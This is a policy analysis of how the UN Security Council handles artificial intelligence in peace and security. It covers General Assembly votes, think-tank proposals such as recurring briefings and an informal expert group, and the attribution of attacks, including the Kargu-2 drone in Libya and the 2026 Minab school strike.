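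Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and referred members to resolution 79/239. Bengio, five months before his appointment to the Panel, said scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi argued for smaller systems that need less data, so that more countries could build their own.

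Members mostly agreed that humans should stay in control of the use of force, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A few connected AI to specific wars. Slovenia's president called Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine testing grounds for new military technology. Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous munitions had been used in that year's fighting with India, and that AI leaves less time for diplomacy. Several African speakers were more concerned about dependence. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister noted that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data.

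Speakers agreed less on what the Council should do. Greece's prime minister wanted it to rise to the challenge of governing AI as it once had with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Poland, speaking as a non-member, thought the Council could lead on rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce them. China asked for a global consensus on governance. The United States said it would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Russia spent much of its time on economic growth and the digital divide. Two permanent members were so far from the Greek and Polish position that a resolution along those lines had little chance.

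On 31 December 2025 four countries issued a statement on AI. It committed only those four governments, not the Council.

### No formal link by August 2026

The Assembly's arrangements did not formally connect these bodies to the Security Council. Under resolution 79/325, the Panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and present their annual report at the Global Dialogue. The resolution does not mention the Council. The summary of the Geneva exchange goes to the First Committee. The Council had not asked for a regular briefing from any of these bodies.

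Other parts of the UN did refer to the Council's discussions of AI. Resolution 79/239 notes the Council's July 2023 meeting on AI, and the Secretary-General's report includes the April 2025 Arria-formula meeting in its survey of UN activity. The Assembly was keeping track of what the Council discussed, but these references gave the Council no new information and no task.

People and governments provided the practical connections between the Council and the UN's other work on AI. South Korea co-sponsored both military AI resolutions in the Assembly and organised the September debate in the Council. Guterres reported to the Assembly and spoke at the Council. Bengio addressed the Council as an academic and later became co-chair of the Panel. Such connections can work well while they last, but South Korea's term on the Council ended in December 2025.

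The Council could have made its own connection to the Panel. The limit on the Panel's mandate doesn't stop Council members from reading its reports. Inviting a co-chair to speak about cyberattacks or disinformation would have needed at most nine votes, with no veto. A resolution making the Council's work on AI permanent would have been much harder to pass, as the votes in the Assembly suggest.

| Assembly decision | Date | For / against / abstaining | Permanent members against |
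|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159 / 2 / 5 | Russia |
| Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | None |
| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | Russia, United States |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167 / 5 / 5 | Russia, United States |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command systems | 1 December 2025 | 118 / 9 / 44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
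| Appointment of the Panel's members | 12 February 2026 | 117 / 2 / 2 | United States |

At least one permanent member opposed every one of these decisions that went to a vote. China opposed none, though it abstained on autonomous weapons. France and the United Kingdom co-sponsored resolution 80/58 but voted against the demand for human control over nuclear command systems, so their support for rules on military AI did not cover every text about their own arsenals. Assembly votes are an imperfect guide to vetoes, because a permanent member can vote no in the Assembly without blocking anything and may prefer to abstain in the Council. Even so, given this record, it seems unlikely that all five would accept a new Council body on AI.

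The Assembly would have to change the Panel's terms before the Panel itself could give the Council scientific advice on military uses. Resolution 79/325 provides for the Assembly to consider whether to continue those terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, which is planned for 2027.

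## September 2026: what the report argues and proposes

By the end of August 2026, the General Assembly had a scientific panel and an annual forum on AI, but the Security Council had no regular way of using either. *Aware but Unwired*, which the Center on International Cooperation (CIC) published on 9 September, centers on this gap. The account below is based on the summary CIC published with the report. The summary does not list authors or describe a method, so it is unclear whether CIC interviewed diplomats, used Council records or did both.

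### Three domains and one diagnosis

CIC sorts AI's effects on peace and security into three domains. The first is military operations, where AI gives armies new capabilities but can make decisions to strike automatic or opaque. CIC sees a growing risk that people will give up responsibility for those decisions, which would make it harder to protect civilians and establish who carried out an attack. The second is civilian and hybrid harm ("hybrid" usually means hostile acts that mix military and non-military methods, often short of open war). AI makes it easier to mount cyberattacks and manipulate information, and much of this falls outside the Council's traditional focus on states. The third is the use of AI for peace, in conflict prevention, mediation, peacebuilding and peacekeeping.

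In all three, CIC finds that the Council is poorly connected to the technological systems that increasingly shape conflicts. It traces this to the Council's design. The Council's founders expected it to deal with actors it could identify, acts it could attribute to them and threats its members would recognise. AI brings in private companies, algorithms whose workings are hard to observe, and digital infrastructure that obscures where an act came from. CIC thinks this matters most when governments dispute who was responsible for an attack or whether it killed civilians.

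The description fits cyberattacks well, but they were hard to attribute before the current wave of AI. Security Council Report describes how attackers hide behind proxy servers and networks of hijacked computers, and sometimes leave false clues that point to someone else. Even when investigators trace an operation to a particular device, they may not learn who ordered it. AI can make such operations easier and more common without changing this basic problem. The Council also has long experience with non-state actors, as its counter-terrorism work has dealt with armed groups and their supporters since at least 2001.

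The mismatch explains much less about AI used for peace. When a UN mission uses software to sort its own incident reports, it is clear who is running it. According to Security Council Report, wider use of AI in peace operations would probably require stronger digital skills, organisational changes and steady backing from member states. Knowing more about who carried out an attack would not help with any of these. CIC's single diagnosis therefore covers at least two problems that need different remedies.

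CIC also argues that the rest of the UN has widened the gap by building panels, reporting arrangements and forums that the Council does not systematically use. It credits the Assembly with "recurring processes on AI in the military domain", but by then the Assembly had arranged only one three-day exchange on the subject, and its more durable bodies cover only civilian AI. The Council was behind, but it had fewer processes on military AI to draw on than CIC's wording suggests.

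### The five gaps and their remedies

CIC divides the problem into five practical gaps and proposes a remedy for each. The table's last column adds who would have to act, which largely determines how realistic each proposal is.

| Gap | CIC's remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks | Recurring briefings on AI | The month's president for a single briefing; the Council as a whole for a fixed schedule |
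| Members do not consistently consider AI in country files | Consistent attention to AI risks in the analysis of each country | Penholders, and the UN officials who write country reports |
| Existing mechanisms struggle to attribute responsibility for AI-enabled risks | Stronger use of expert mechanisms to monitor violations that involve technology | Panels of experts within their present mandates; the Council if a mandate has to change |
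| It is unclear what AI means for finding a threat to the peace under Article 39 | Clarification of how AI relates to such findings and to what the Council does next | Council members, with no permanent member opposed if they use a resolution |
| The Council lags behind the wider UN in using AI to strengthen its own work | Better use of AI in prevention, mediation, peace operations and sanctions monitoring | UN officials and missions, and the states that fund and authorise them |

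CIC calls adaptation "the most realistic path forward" because the permanent members do not agree on anything more ambitious. Some of the adaptations need their agreement too. A panel of experts gets its mandate from a sanctions resolution, so any permanent member could veto a new technical task for it. Any of them could also veto a resolution on AI and Article 39, and a presidential statement on the subject would need the agreement of all fifteen Council members. The other proposals could start small without a vote. A Council president can invite an expert, a penholder can add a sentence about AI to a draft, and a mission can test software.

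### What recurring briefings would supply

The first gap is the one the Council could begin to close most quickly. Until September 2026, a Council president invited technical experts for each formal meeting on AI. All ten elected members changed between the first such meeting, in July 2023, and the open debate of September 2025, so only the five permanent members were on the Council for both. Nobody had the job of telling the newer members what the Council had already asked or learned.

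Regular briefings would help with this. New members would get the same grounding as their predecessors, the Council could ask the same question every six months and hear what had changed, and UN officials would have a date to prepare for.

Slovenia proposed something similar in the September 2025 debate. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the Council would receive regular briefings on how AI affects international peace and security and the items already on its agenda. Stimson thought this could be a practical way forward.

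The link to existing agenda items is the more useful half of Slovenia's proposal. Stimson found that speakers in the debate raised a wide range of concerns, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, online extremism and unequal access to technology. Some of their points were about other technologies. Stimson concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus if it took the subject further. A twice-yearly briefing on AI in general would invite the same range of concerns. A briefing on faked audio in an election that a UN mission is helping to organise would give members a more manageable question, such as whether the mission needs staff who can detect fakes.

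The Council would also have to decide whom to invite. The Scientific Panel could report on what commercial models can do and how they fail, but its mandate excludes military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is better placed to answer questions about war, through its Centre of Excellence. UNIDIR (2026) describes the centre as a permanent, global platform for AI governance in peace and security. The centre would not depend on which countries are on the Council, but it was only three months old when CIC published its report.

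Companies know their own products best, but they also have products to sell and reputations to protect. A week after *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation published a separate paper, *Tech at the Table*, on how to structure companies' participation in international AI governance so that it adds knowledge and supports accountability. If the Council hears from companies in a public briefing, others can check what they said. A closed meeting may get franker answers, as Kenya's 2021 meeting with social media companies probably did.

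### What briefings would leave out

A briefing cannot establish what a particular system did in an attack. An expert can explain how targeting software tends to fail, for example by treating an old building record as current. Finding out whether it failed that way in a specific strike requires logs, images and orders that the army and its suppliers hold. Council members could ask for these records, but a briefing would not give them the power to obtain the material.

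The June 2026 exchange in Geneva showed this limit. According to Klare, government and academic experts told delegates how armed forces were applying AI. Klare's example of such use is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The United States did not attend. The US ambassador would normally be present in the Council, which is an advantage over Geneva, but could answer in general terms or not at all.

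Briefings would not give members independent tests of AI models either. The Scientific Panel reported in July 2026 that most countries could not assess the most capable models themselves. A briefer would mostly pass on results from tests run by companies, government institutes or academics. Members would still gain from hearing how reliable those tests were, especially if the briefer had no stake in the results.

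Even regular meetings face political resistance. In June 2024 Russia told the Council that it did not support raising awareness of information security "through the convening of regular meetings of the Security Council", according to Security Council Report. It added that until states could solve the problem of attribution, such discussions might become an exchange of unsubstantiated allegations. Russia made a similar argument about AI in September 2025. According to the Stimson Center, it said that work in the Council would duplicate that of other bodies, including the expert group on autonomous weapons and the Global Mechanism, the General Assembly's new forum on cyber issues.

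Russia cannot veto an invitation to a speaker, but any member can keep a request for regular briefings out of a presidential statement, as one did with Switzerland's draft in 2024. Recurring briefings on AI would therefore probably have to begin with several presidents agreeing to schedule them. That would be an improvement, but the briefings would still depend on whoever holds the presidency.

### Security Council Report's expert group

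Security Council Report published its own study of the problem on 27 March 2026, more than five months before CIC's report. The study covers information technology and other emerging technologies as well as AI. It calls on the Council to engage more systematically and to complement the Assembly's work. It also recommends that the Council look ahead, because a technology's risks may become fully visible only after it is widely deployed, when they are harder to contain.

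The report's most substantial recommendation is to create an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. According to Security Council Report, the group would keep members engaged between formal meetings and help bring technology into existing agenda items. The Council already has an informal expert group on women, peace and security, and that group's record gives an idea of how one on technology might work.

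That group often discusses one country at a time. At a meeting on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November 2023, participants reported that women running for election faced hate speech and harassment online and offline, and that the UN mission had passed information about specific incidents to the authorities. The mission had also supported "situation rooms" to help detect and respond to attacks on women voters, candidates and observers. At a meeting on Myanmar in September 2024, the group heard about sexually explicit images and threats of violence directed at women associated with the resistance. Summaries of both meetings appeared as Council documents within about six weeks.

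A group that worked this way on AI would address the first two gaps together. Members could question the people running a mission, and a written summary would give penholders material to use when a mandate came up for renewal. A general briefing seldom does this, because it is rarely about one place and has no obvious next step.

The comparison is limited because women, peace and security is an established Council theme with an annual debate and regular reports from the Secretary-General, and technology has neither. In Council usage, an "expert" is normally the diplomat in each delegation who follows a subject, and that person may have no technical training. An expert group on technology would have to bring in outside engineers and investigators, so it would complement CIC's briefings but could not replace them.

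The study also recommends an aide-memoire, a running record of language on technology that the Council has already agreed. UN staff would maintain it. Security Council Report includes a preliminary version, arranged by theme and, where relevant, by country. In negotiations, drafters could point to wording in the record that earlier members accepted. New members could also use it to learn what the Council has said before.

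The record would at first contain little about AI itself. Even the October 2024 presidential statement does not mention AI. The record would be more immediately useful on disinformation, drones and terrorists' use of the internet. Drafters could adapt some of that language to AI, for instance by applying an existing line on false information to synthetic video.

Security Council Report makes four further recommendations:

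- Council members and others would use a voluntary commitments initiative to keep attention on the subject.
- States would strengthen links between the Council and the Assembly, partly through "groups of friends", which are informal coalitions of governments with a shared interest, and partly through regular exchanges with the Global Mechanism.
- Members would make fuller use of existing working methods to raise serious cyber incidents when they cannot get a formal meeting.
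- A multi-stakeholder working group would share information and help with coordination and analysis.

The exchanges with the Global Mechanism would be more helpful on cyber threats than on military AI, for which the Assembly had no standing forum.

The main difference is that CIC's proposals rely more on the Council itself, while Security Council Report addresses some of its options to states outside the Council, UN staff, companies and non-governmental organisations. Those groups could begin while Council members were still arguing. The two sets of proposals are otherwise compatible, because an informal expert group is not the kind of dedicated subsidiary body that CIC considers out of reach.

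### Why CIC rules out a new body or agenda item for now

CIC thinks the permanent members are currently too divided to agree on either step. Nine votes could still add an agenda item, but it would not achieve much, because the Council can already discuss AI under an existing one. A separate item would make the subject more visible and easier to return to, but it would not bring in experts or oblige members to agree on anything.

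A subsidiary body could do more, because it would have a chair, regular meetings and perhaps its own staff. But it would also give opponents a new place to obstruct. The Council's sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, and a committee on AI would probably do the same. Russia or the United States could then block it from requesting a report or choosing a speaker, without having to cast a public veto. This risk of obstruction is a stronger argument for CIC's position than the difficulty of creating the body.

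Governments can also take up AI outside the Council. France generally supports Council discussion of AI, but in the September 2025 debate it stressed working with other processes, including the international AI summits, according to the Stimson Center. France had hosted the most recent summit that February. The summit endorsed a declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons, as Security Council Report notes. Willing states can agree on a text like that without Russia's consent or a new Council committee. The text wouldn't be binding, but most of what a committee on AI could realistically agree on wouldn't be either.

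The Council's work on small arms also favours adaptation, because it began in individual conflicts long before any general resolution. But this route is slow and easily interrupted, and AI systems are changing much faster than rifles did.

### Political will or machinery

CIC argues that the Council lacks political will more than it lacks machinery. The US position is a fair test of this, because it changed while the Council's procedures stayed the same. In December 2024 the United States used its presidency to hold the Council's second formal meeting on AI. Nine months later, under a new administration, it rejected global governance of AI, a change that no new committee or briefing schedule would have prevented. The Stimson Center remarked on the difference in tone.

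A meeting held two weeks after the Center on International Cooperation (CIC) published its report supports the same conclusion. On 23 September 2026 France, then president of the Council, convened a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models available. It needed no new body to do so. According to CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the United States and China took opposite positions, and the US representative warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Council could arrange a high-level meeting on a difficult subject, but the disagreement over what should follow did not narrow.

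Switzerland's 2024 draft, which asked for much of what CIC now proposes, is perhaps the clearest evidence. The Council already had the means to receive the information, but one member refused.

Some Council members do have the will, though. In June 2024 South Korea delivered a joint statement on cyber threats for 63 states and the European Union, asking for a more "comprehensive, responsive, and evidence-based approach". France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 63, according to Security Council Report. A minority can therefore hold back a fairly large group of willing states, at least where the Council needs consensus or a permanent member's consent.

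The group of committed members looks smaller on AI. Slovenia initiated the joint statement of 31 December 2025 on AI and international peace and security, and only Denmark, France and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The United Kingdom had organised the Council's first AI meeting and South Korea its first open debate on AI, but neither joined the statement, though this does not show that they disagreed with it. The statement was still a poor basis for lasting work, because Slovenia left the Council the day it was issued and the terms of Denmark and Greece end with 2026, leaving France as the only one of the four still on the Council.

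This turnover is the best argument against attributing everything to political will. South Korea's September 2025 debate attracted much interest but led to no regular follow-up, and South Korea left the Council three months later. An expert group or an agreed series of briefings would have given the remaining members something to continue, though it would not have changed Washington's or Moscow's position.

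## Country cases and the question of who is responsible

Single incidents test the Council's political will better than general debates do, because members have to decide what to say about a particular attack and suspect. The second and third gaps on the Center on International Cooperation (CIC)'s list, AI in country files and attribution, both concern such incidents. CIC writes of "faceless attacks" that obscure who is responsible. But AI had no known part in most of the high-technology attacks the Council has discussed since 2020. In Libya and Iran, where it may have played a part, investigators could say with some confidence whose forces had used the weapon, but had much more trouble establishing what the software had done.

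### Three steps from an attack to a responsible state

Attribution begins with identifying the technical source, which may be a device, a network, a launch site or a make of weapon. A missile leaves fragments and often a radar track, while the data left by a cyberattack is scattered over several countries, much of it on privately owned networks. Security Council Report notes that analyzing this data takes a lot of resources and can go wrong.

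Investigators then have to find out who ordered the act, usually from intercepted messages, informants or an admission. Many governments want a high degree of certainty before they publicly accuse another state. Governments also often keep such evidence secret to protect their sources, so other states cannot check their conclusions.

The last step is to establish whether a state is legally responsible. A state is responsible for what its own armed forces and agencies do, even when they exceed their orders. This rule appears in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, which courts widely treat as a guide to existing law. If a hacker group or militia carried out the attack, the accuser has to show that the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

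The bar for holding a state responsible for the acts of a group it supports is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the abuses of Nicaragua's contra rebels merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. To be responsible, it would have needed effective control of the operations in question. Security Council Report lists funding, operational support and knowing tolerance among the links an accuser might demonstrate in a cyber case. Under the Court's approach, funding alone would not be enough. Tolerance could make a government responsible for failing to stop the attackers, but not for the attack itself.

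### Georgia, Lebanon and Poland

The table lists six incidents in the order in which they happened. AI may have played a part in only two of them.

| Incident | How it reached the Council | Result there | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Georgia, October 2019 | "Any other business", March 2020 | No outcome | None reported |
| Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020 | Report by a panel of experts, March 2021 | Panel reported breaches of the arms embargo | Possible autonomous attack, unproven |
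| Attack on the tanker *Mercer Street* off Oman, July 2021 | "Any other business", August 2021 | No outcome | None reported |
| Exploding devices in Lebanon, September 2024 | Formal meeting | No text adopted | None reported |
| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Emergency briefing | No text adopted | None reported |
| Strike on a school in Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Emergency meeting, then closed consultations | No text on the strike | US forces were using an AI-enabled targeting system; its part in this strike is in dispute |

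The attack on Georgia hit government institutions, courts, media outlets and companies. Georgia described it in a letter to the Council's president on 21 February 2020, almost four months later, but did not formally ask for a meeting and then approached some members informally. According to Security Council Report, members seem to have considered an open briefing and settled on a closed discussion, partly because of the scale of the attack and partly because some had reservations about meeting in public. Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack. Russia replied that nobody had provided evidence. The dispute was over the first two steps. The legal step was easy if the accusation was right, because an intelligence agency is part of the state.

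The *Mercer Street* case was similar. Liberia, Romania and the United Kingdom wrote that it was "highly likely" that Iran had attacked the ship with one or more drones. Iran denied it, and members discussed the matter in private.

Pagers and hand-held radios exploded across Lebanon on 17 and 18 September 2024, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. Lebanon requested an emergency session, Algeria pushed for it as a Council member, and the Council held a formal meeting on 20 September. Lebanon called the attack a cyber operation, but later reporting suggested that explosives had been hidden in the devices before delivery, which is closer to conventional sabotage. Company records were among the first leads on who was responsible. The pagers carried a Taiwanese firm's brand, and that firm said a company in Hungary had made them under licence. In November, the Israeli prime minister's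 office confirmed that Benjamin Netanyahu had approved the operation.

At that meeting, Russia unexpectedly encouraged Lebanon to use a UN directory of government contacts for cyber incidents to clarify what had happened. Governments set up the directory through the General Assembly, and 121 states had named a contact by January 2026. It can help two governments avoid a misunderstanding, but it cannot make either of them hand over evidence.

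Poland also got a meeting quickly. It reported that Russian drones had entered its airspace on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and the Council held an emergency briefing on 12 September. Russia called the allegations baseless. If Russian forces launched the drones, Russia was legally responsible for their flight. But a flight path alone cannot show whether the crossing was intentional, because electronic jamming can send a drone off course.

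Many incidents never reach a Council meeting. Albania told the Council in September 2022 that it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack on its government systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Moldova wrote to the Council in September 2025 about cyberattacks and disinformation that it blamed on Russia. Security Council Report found that states sending such letters have generally not asked the Council to meet about the incident, and that few use the Charter's language on threats to the peace. The Council is therefore silent partly because the affected states do not ask it to meet, and they may doubt that a meeting would help.

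### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

The best-known case of possible AI use in a Council document comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described how forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel wrote that drones or lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and convoys. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small explosive drone that destroys itself when it attacks. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

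The passage does not establish that a machine chose to kill people by itself, although some news outlets read it as the first such case. It mentions ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons together without attributing any attack to one or the other. "Remotely engaged" could mean that a person was in control. The line about programming describes what a weapon could do, and the panel did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed. STM's chief executive later said that the drone does not attack unless an operator tells it to, although the company had a commercial interest in playing down the story. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was present, but investigators would need data stored on the weapon or the operator's records to learn whether a person picked its target.

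The panel did well on the questions within its mandate. It identified the weapon, the manufacturer and the side that used it, and found that Turkey had broken the embargo by supplying advanced arms. It came across possible autonomy while routinely listing weapons, which supports CIC's view that existing expert bodies can monitor technology. But when the Council renewed the panel's mandate the following month, it did not ask the experts to find out how the drones had operated.

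### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

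By late March, a preliminary US military investigation had found that an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake, according to a New York Times report cited in L'Orient Today's *UN Security Council to meet on Iran Friday*. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, but that the US had still not claimed responsibility by September. On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime.

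AI's part is much less clear. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This shows that AI was used in the campaign, but not that it selected the school. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review named three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline overstates that reported finding. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do,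 but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

These accounts can all be true. Software that works as intended can pass on an old record before anyone checks it. The table traces the strike from the first piece of data to the company that supplied the system.

| Link | Evidence an investigator would need | Who probably holds it | Council tool that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
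| Data | The target record, its date and any warning attached to it | US military intelligence | An investigation, if the United States cooperates |
| Model | Logs of what the software displayed, ranked or recommended | The US military, perhaps with Palantir | An expert briefing on how such systems fail, but not the logs |
| Analyst | The checks made, the time available and any doubts raised | US Central Command | An investigation with access to witnesses |
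| Commander | The order, and what the commander knew when giving it | US Central Command and the Pentagon | The same; members can also question the US ambassador |
| State | Launch records and missile fragments | The United States and Iran | UN monitoring of attacks on schools; a briefing by the fact-finding mission |
| Supplier | Test results, known faults and the terms of use | Palantir and the makers of any AI models inside the system | An invitation to a formal, closed or Arria-formula meeting |

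The public evidence is strongest on the data. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. The Jerusalem Post, again citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command used outdated information to create the target coordinates. Such an error can happen without AI. No public account settles the important question about the model, which is whether Maven passed the record on, gave it a misleading appearance of certainty, or flagged a problem.

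The analyst's responsibility depends largely on how much time was available to check each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each one, because planners prepare many targets before a war begins. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, and analysts would have had less time to check targets added during the fighting. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. Review also does little good if the reviewer relies on the same outdated record that the software used.

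Accounts of the commanders' decisions differ. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its framing needs caution, but the claim comes from an American news organisation. If the report is right, people overrode a computer system's warning, which is nearly the opposite of a machine failure. According to AsiaOne, the UN mission found that the United States had acted on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. An outdated record of the building and a bad tip about a visitor are different mistakes. Both may have happened, but only US records could show how they were connected.

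None of this matters very much for state responsibility, because the armed forces are part of the state even when a software error comes between the data and the order. It matters more for individual guilt, which depends on what people knew. The mission found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The mission had asked for information and tried to meet US officials, but according to Lotz it received no response.

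### What the suppliers know

Companies are last in the chain of responsibility and the hardest for the Council to reach. The Council's decisions bind states, so it would normally have to order a government to obtain a company's records. A binding order to the United States about its own military contractors would face an American veto. The Council can invite a company to speak, but the company can decline or give only a general presentation.

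Suppliers may also know less than outsiders assume. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The military customer may keep the record of prompts and responses, so an inquiry would need more than the developer's testimony.

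*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government disclosed its use of Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran while it was defending Musk's data centre in a federal lawsuit. The disclosure does not connect Grok to Minab, but it shows that governments sometimes reveal military uses of AI when they have their own reasons to, in this case to help a supplier.

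Companies have cooperated with the UN on less secret matters. In Colombia, the UN human rights office documented how armed groups used social media to recruit children and raised the problem with Meta and TikTok, according to Security Council Report's *Open Briefing on “Children, Technology, and Education in Conflict”* (2026). Those companies could act on accounts visible on their own platforms, but target logs on a classified network would be harder for a company to see.

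### How the Council took up Minab

The strike came before the Council on the day it happened. Iran sent a letter requesting an emergency meeting to stop what it called aggression and to "ensure accountability" (Security Council Report, 2026). The United Kingdom, which held the presidency, scheduled the meeting under the existing item on the Middle East. Guterres cited Iranian media reports of at least 85 deaths at the school, and Iran's delegate called the strike a war crime. The United Kingdom, Denmark, France, Greece and Latvia did not condemn the reported hits on two Iranian schools, though the reports were only hours old, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). The session summary in the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East* does not mention AI.

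Two days later, on 2 March, the Council discussed children, technology and education in conflict. The United States, which had just taken over the presidency, had planned the meeting before the war, and Melania Trump chaired it. According to the United Nations' *Children, Technology and Education in Conflict* (2026), the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told members about reports that a strike on a school in Minab had killed possibly dozens of children. She said US authorities were looking into the reports. But the meeting was mainly about using digital tools to keep children learning when schools close.

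Russia then asked for closed consultations, which were held on 27 March. According to diplomatic sources in Dawn's *UNSC holds closed-door session on Iran school bombing* (2026), several delegations expressed concern about the school, and some, including France and the United Kingdom, wanted an investigation. In its own published account, Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN blamed American and Israeli aggression and put the death toll at 175 or more. There is no official record to check either version against. Also on 27 March, the Human Rights Council, a separate UN body in Geneva, held a public debate on the strike. In OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), Türk described the "visceral horror" of the bombing, and Dawn reports that he urged Washington to finish its investigation and publish the results.

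The Council has a mechanism that covers attacks on schools. Resolution 1612 of 2005 set up UN monitoring of grave violations against children in war. Since 2011, the Secretary-General has been able to list a party in the annex to his annual report for attacking schools. The list includes state forces, among them Russia's and Israel's. The monitors establish that an attack happened and who carried it out, but they have no special access to targeting software.

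Minab came up again in June 2026 at the annual debate on that report, summarised in the United Nations' *‘Children Are Not Expendable’, UN Officials Stress* (2026). Iran described the strike, and Catherine Russell, head of the UN children's agency UNICEF, separately listed AI-supported targeting as a concern. The United States argued that deliberate killing of children by armed groups was a grave violation, but that incidental killing of civilians by a state's forces was not. It also said the report reinforced its decision to stop working with the UN office on children and armed conflict. In that year's debate on protecting civilians, speakers again discussed AI as a general trend in warfare, according to the United Nations.

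On this evidence, CIC is right about the second gap. Members discussed AI in thematic debates and Minab in meetings on Iran, but the published summaries do not show anyone connecting the two. Summaries leave things out, and someone may have made the connection in private in March, but if so, it had no visible effect on what followed.

### Concealment and vetoes as the simpler explanation

A sceptic can reply that AI has little to do with the Council's silence. States hide evidence, permanent members protect themselves and their allies, and the Council would be just as silent if officers had picked every target without AI.

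A close precedent is from May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency, partly because its maps and databases did not show that the embassy had moved. A week after the bombing, the Council adopted a presidential statement that expressed distress, noted that NATO had opened an investigation, and said the Council would await the results. The Council left the inquiry to NATO even though China is a permanent member.

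The Council could attribute responsibility for chemical attacks in Syria only while its permanent members allowed it to. In 2015 it unanimously created a joint mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was using such weapons there. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017. Later that year Russia vetoed attempts to extend the mandate, and the mechanism closed.

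The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026) recalls that soon after the Iran war began, the Council adopted resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's "egregious" attacks on neighbouring Gulf states. Iran has no veto, but its attacks were also more numerous (Bahrain alone counted 808 missiles and drones by mid-2026) and hit countries that said they were not parties to the war, so the difference from the Council's treatment of Minab is not purely political. Still, it is hard to argue that the Council could not respond to Minab because it did not know who was responsible. Within a month, France and the United Kingdom were among those asking for an investigation.

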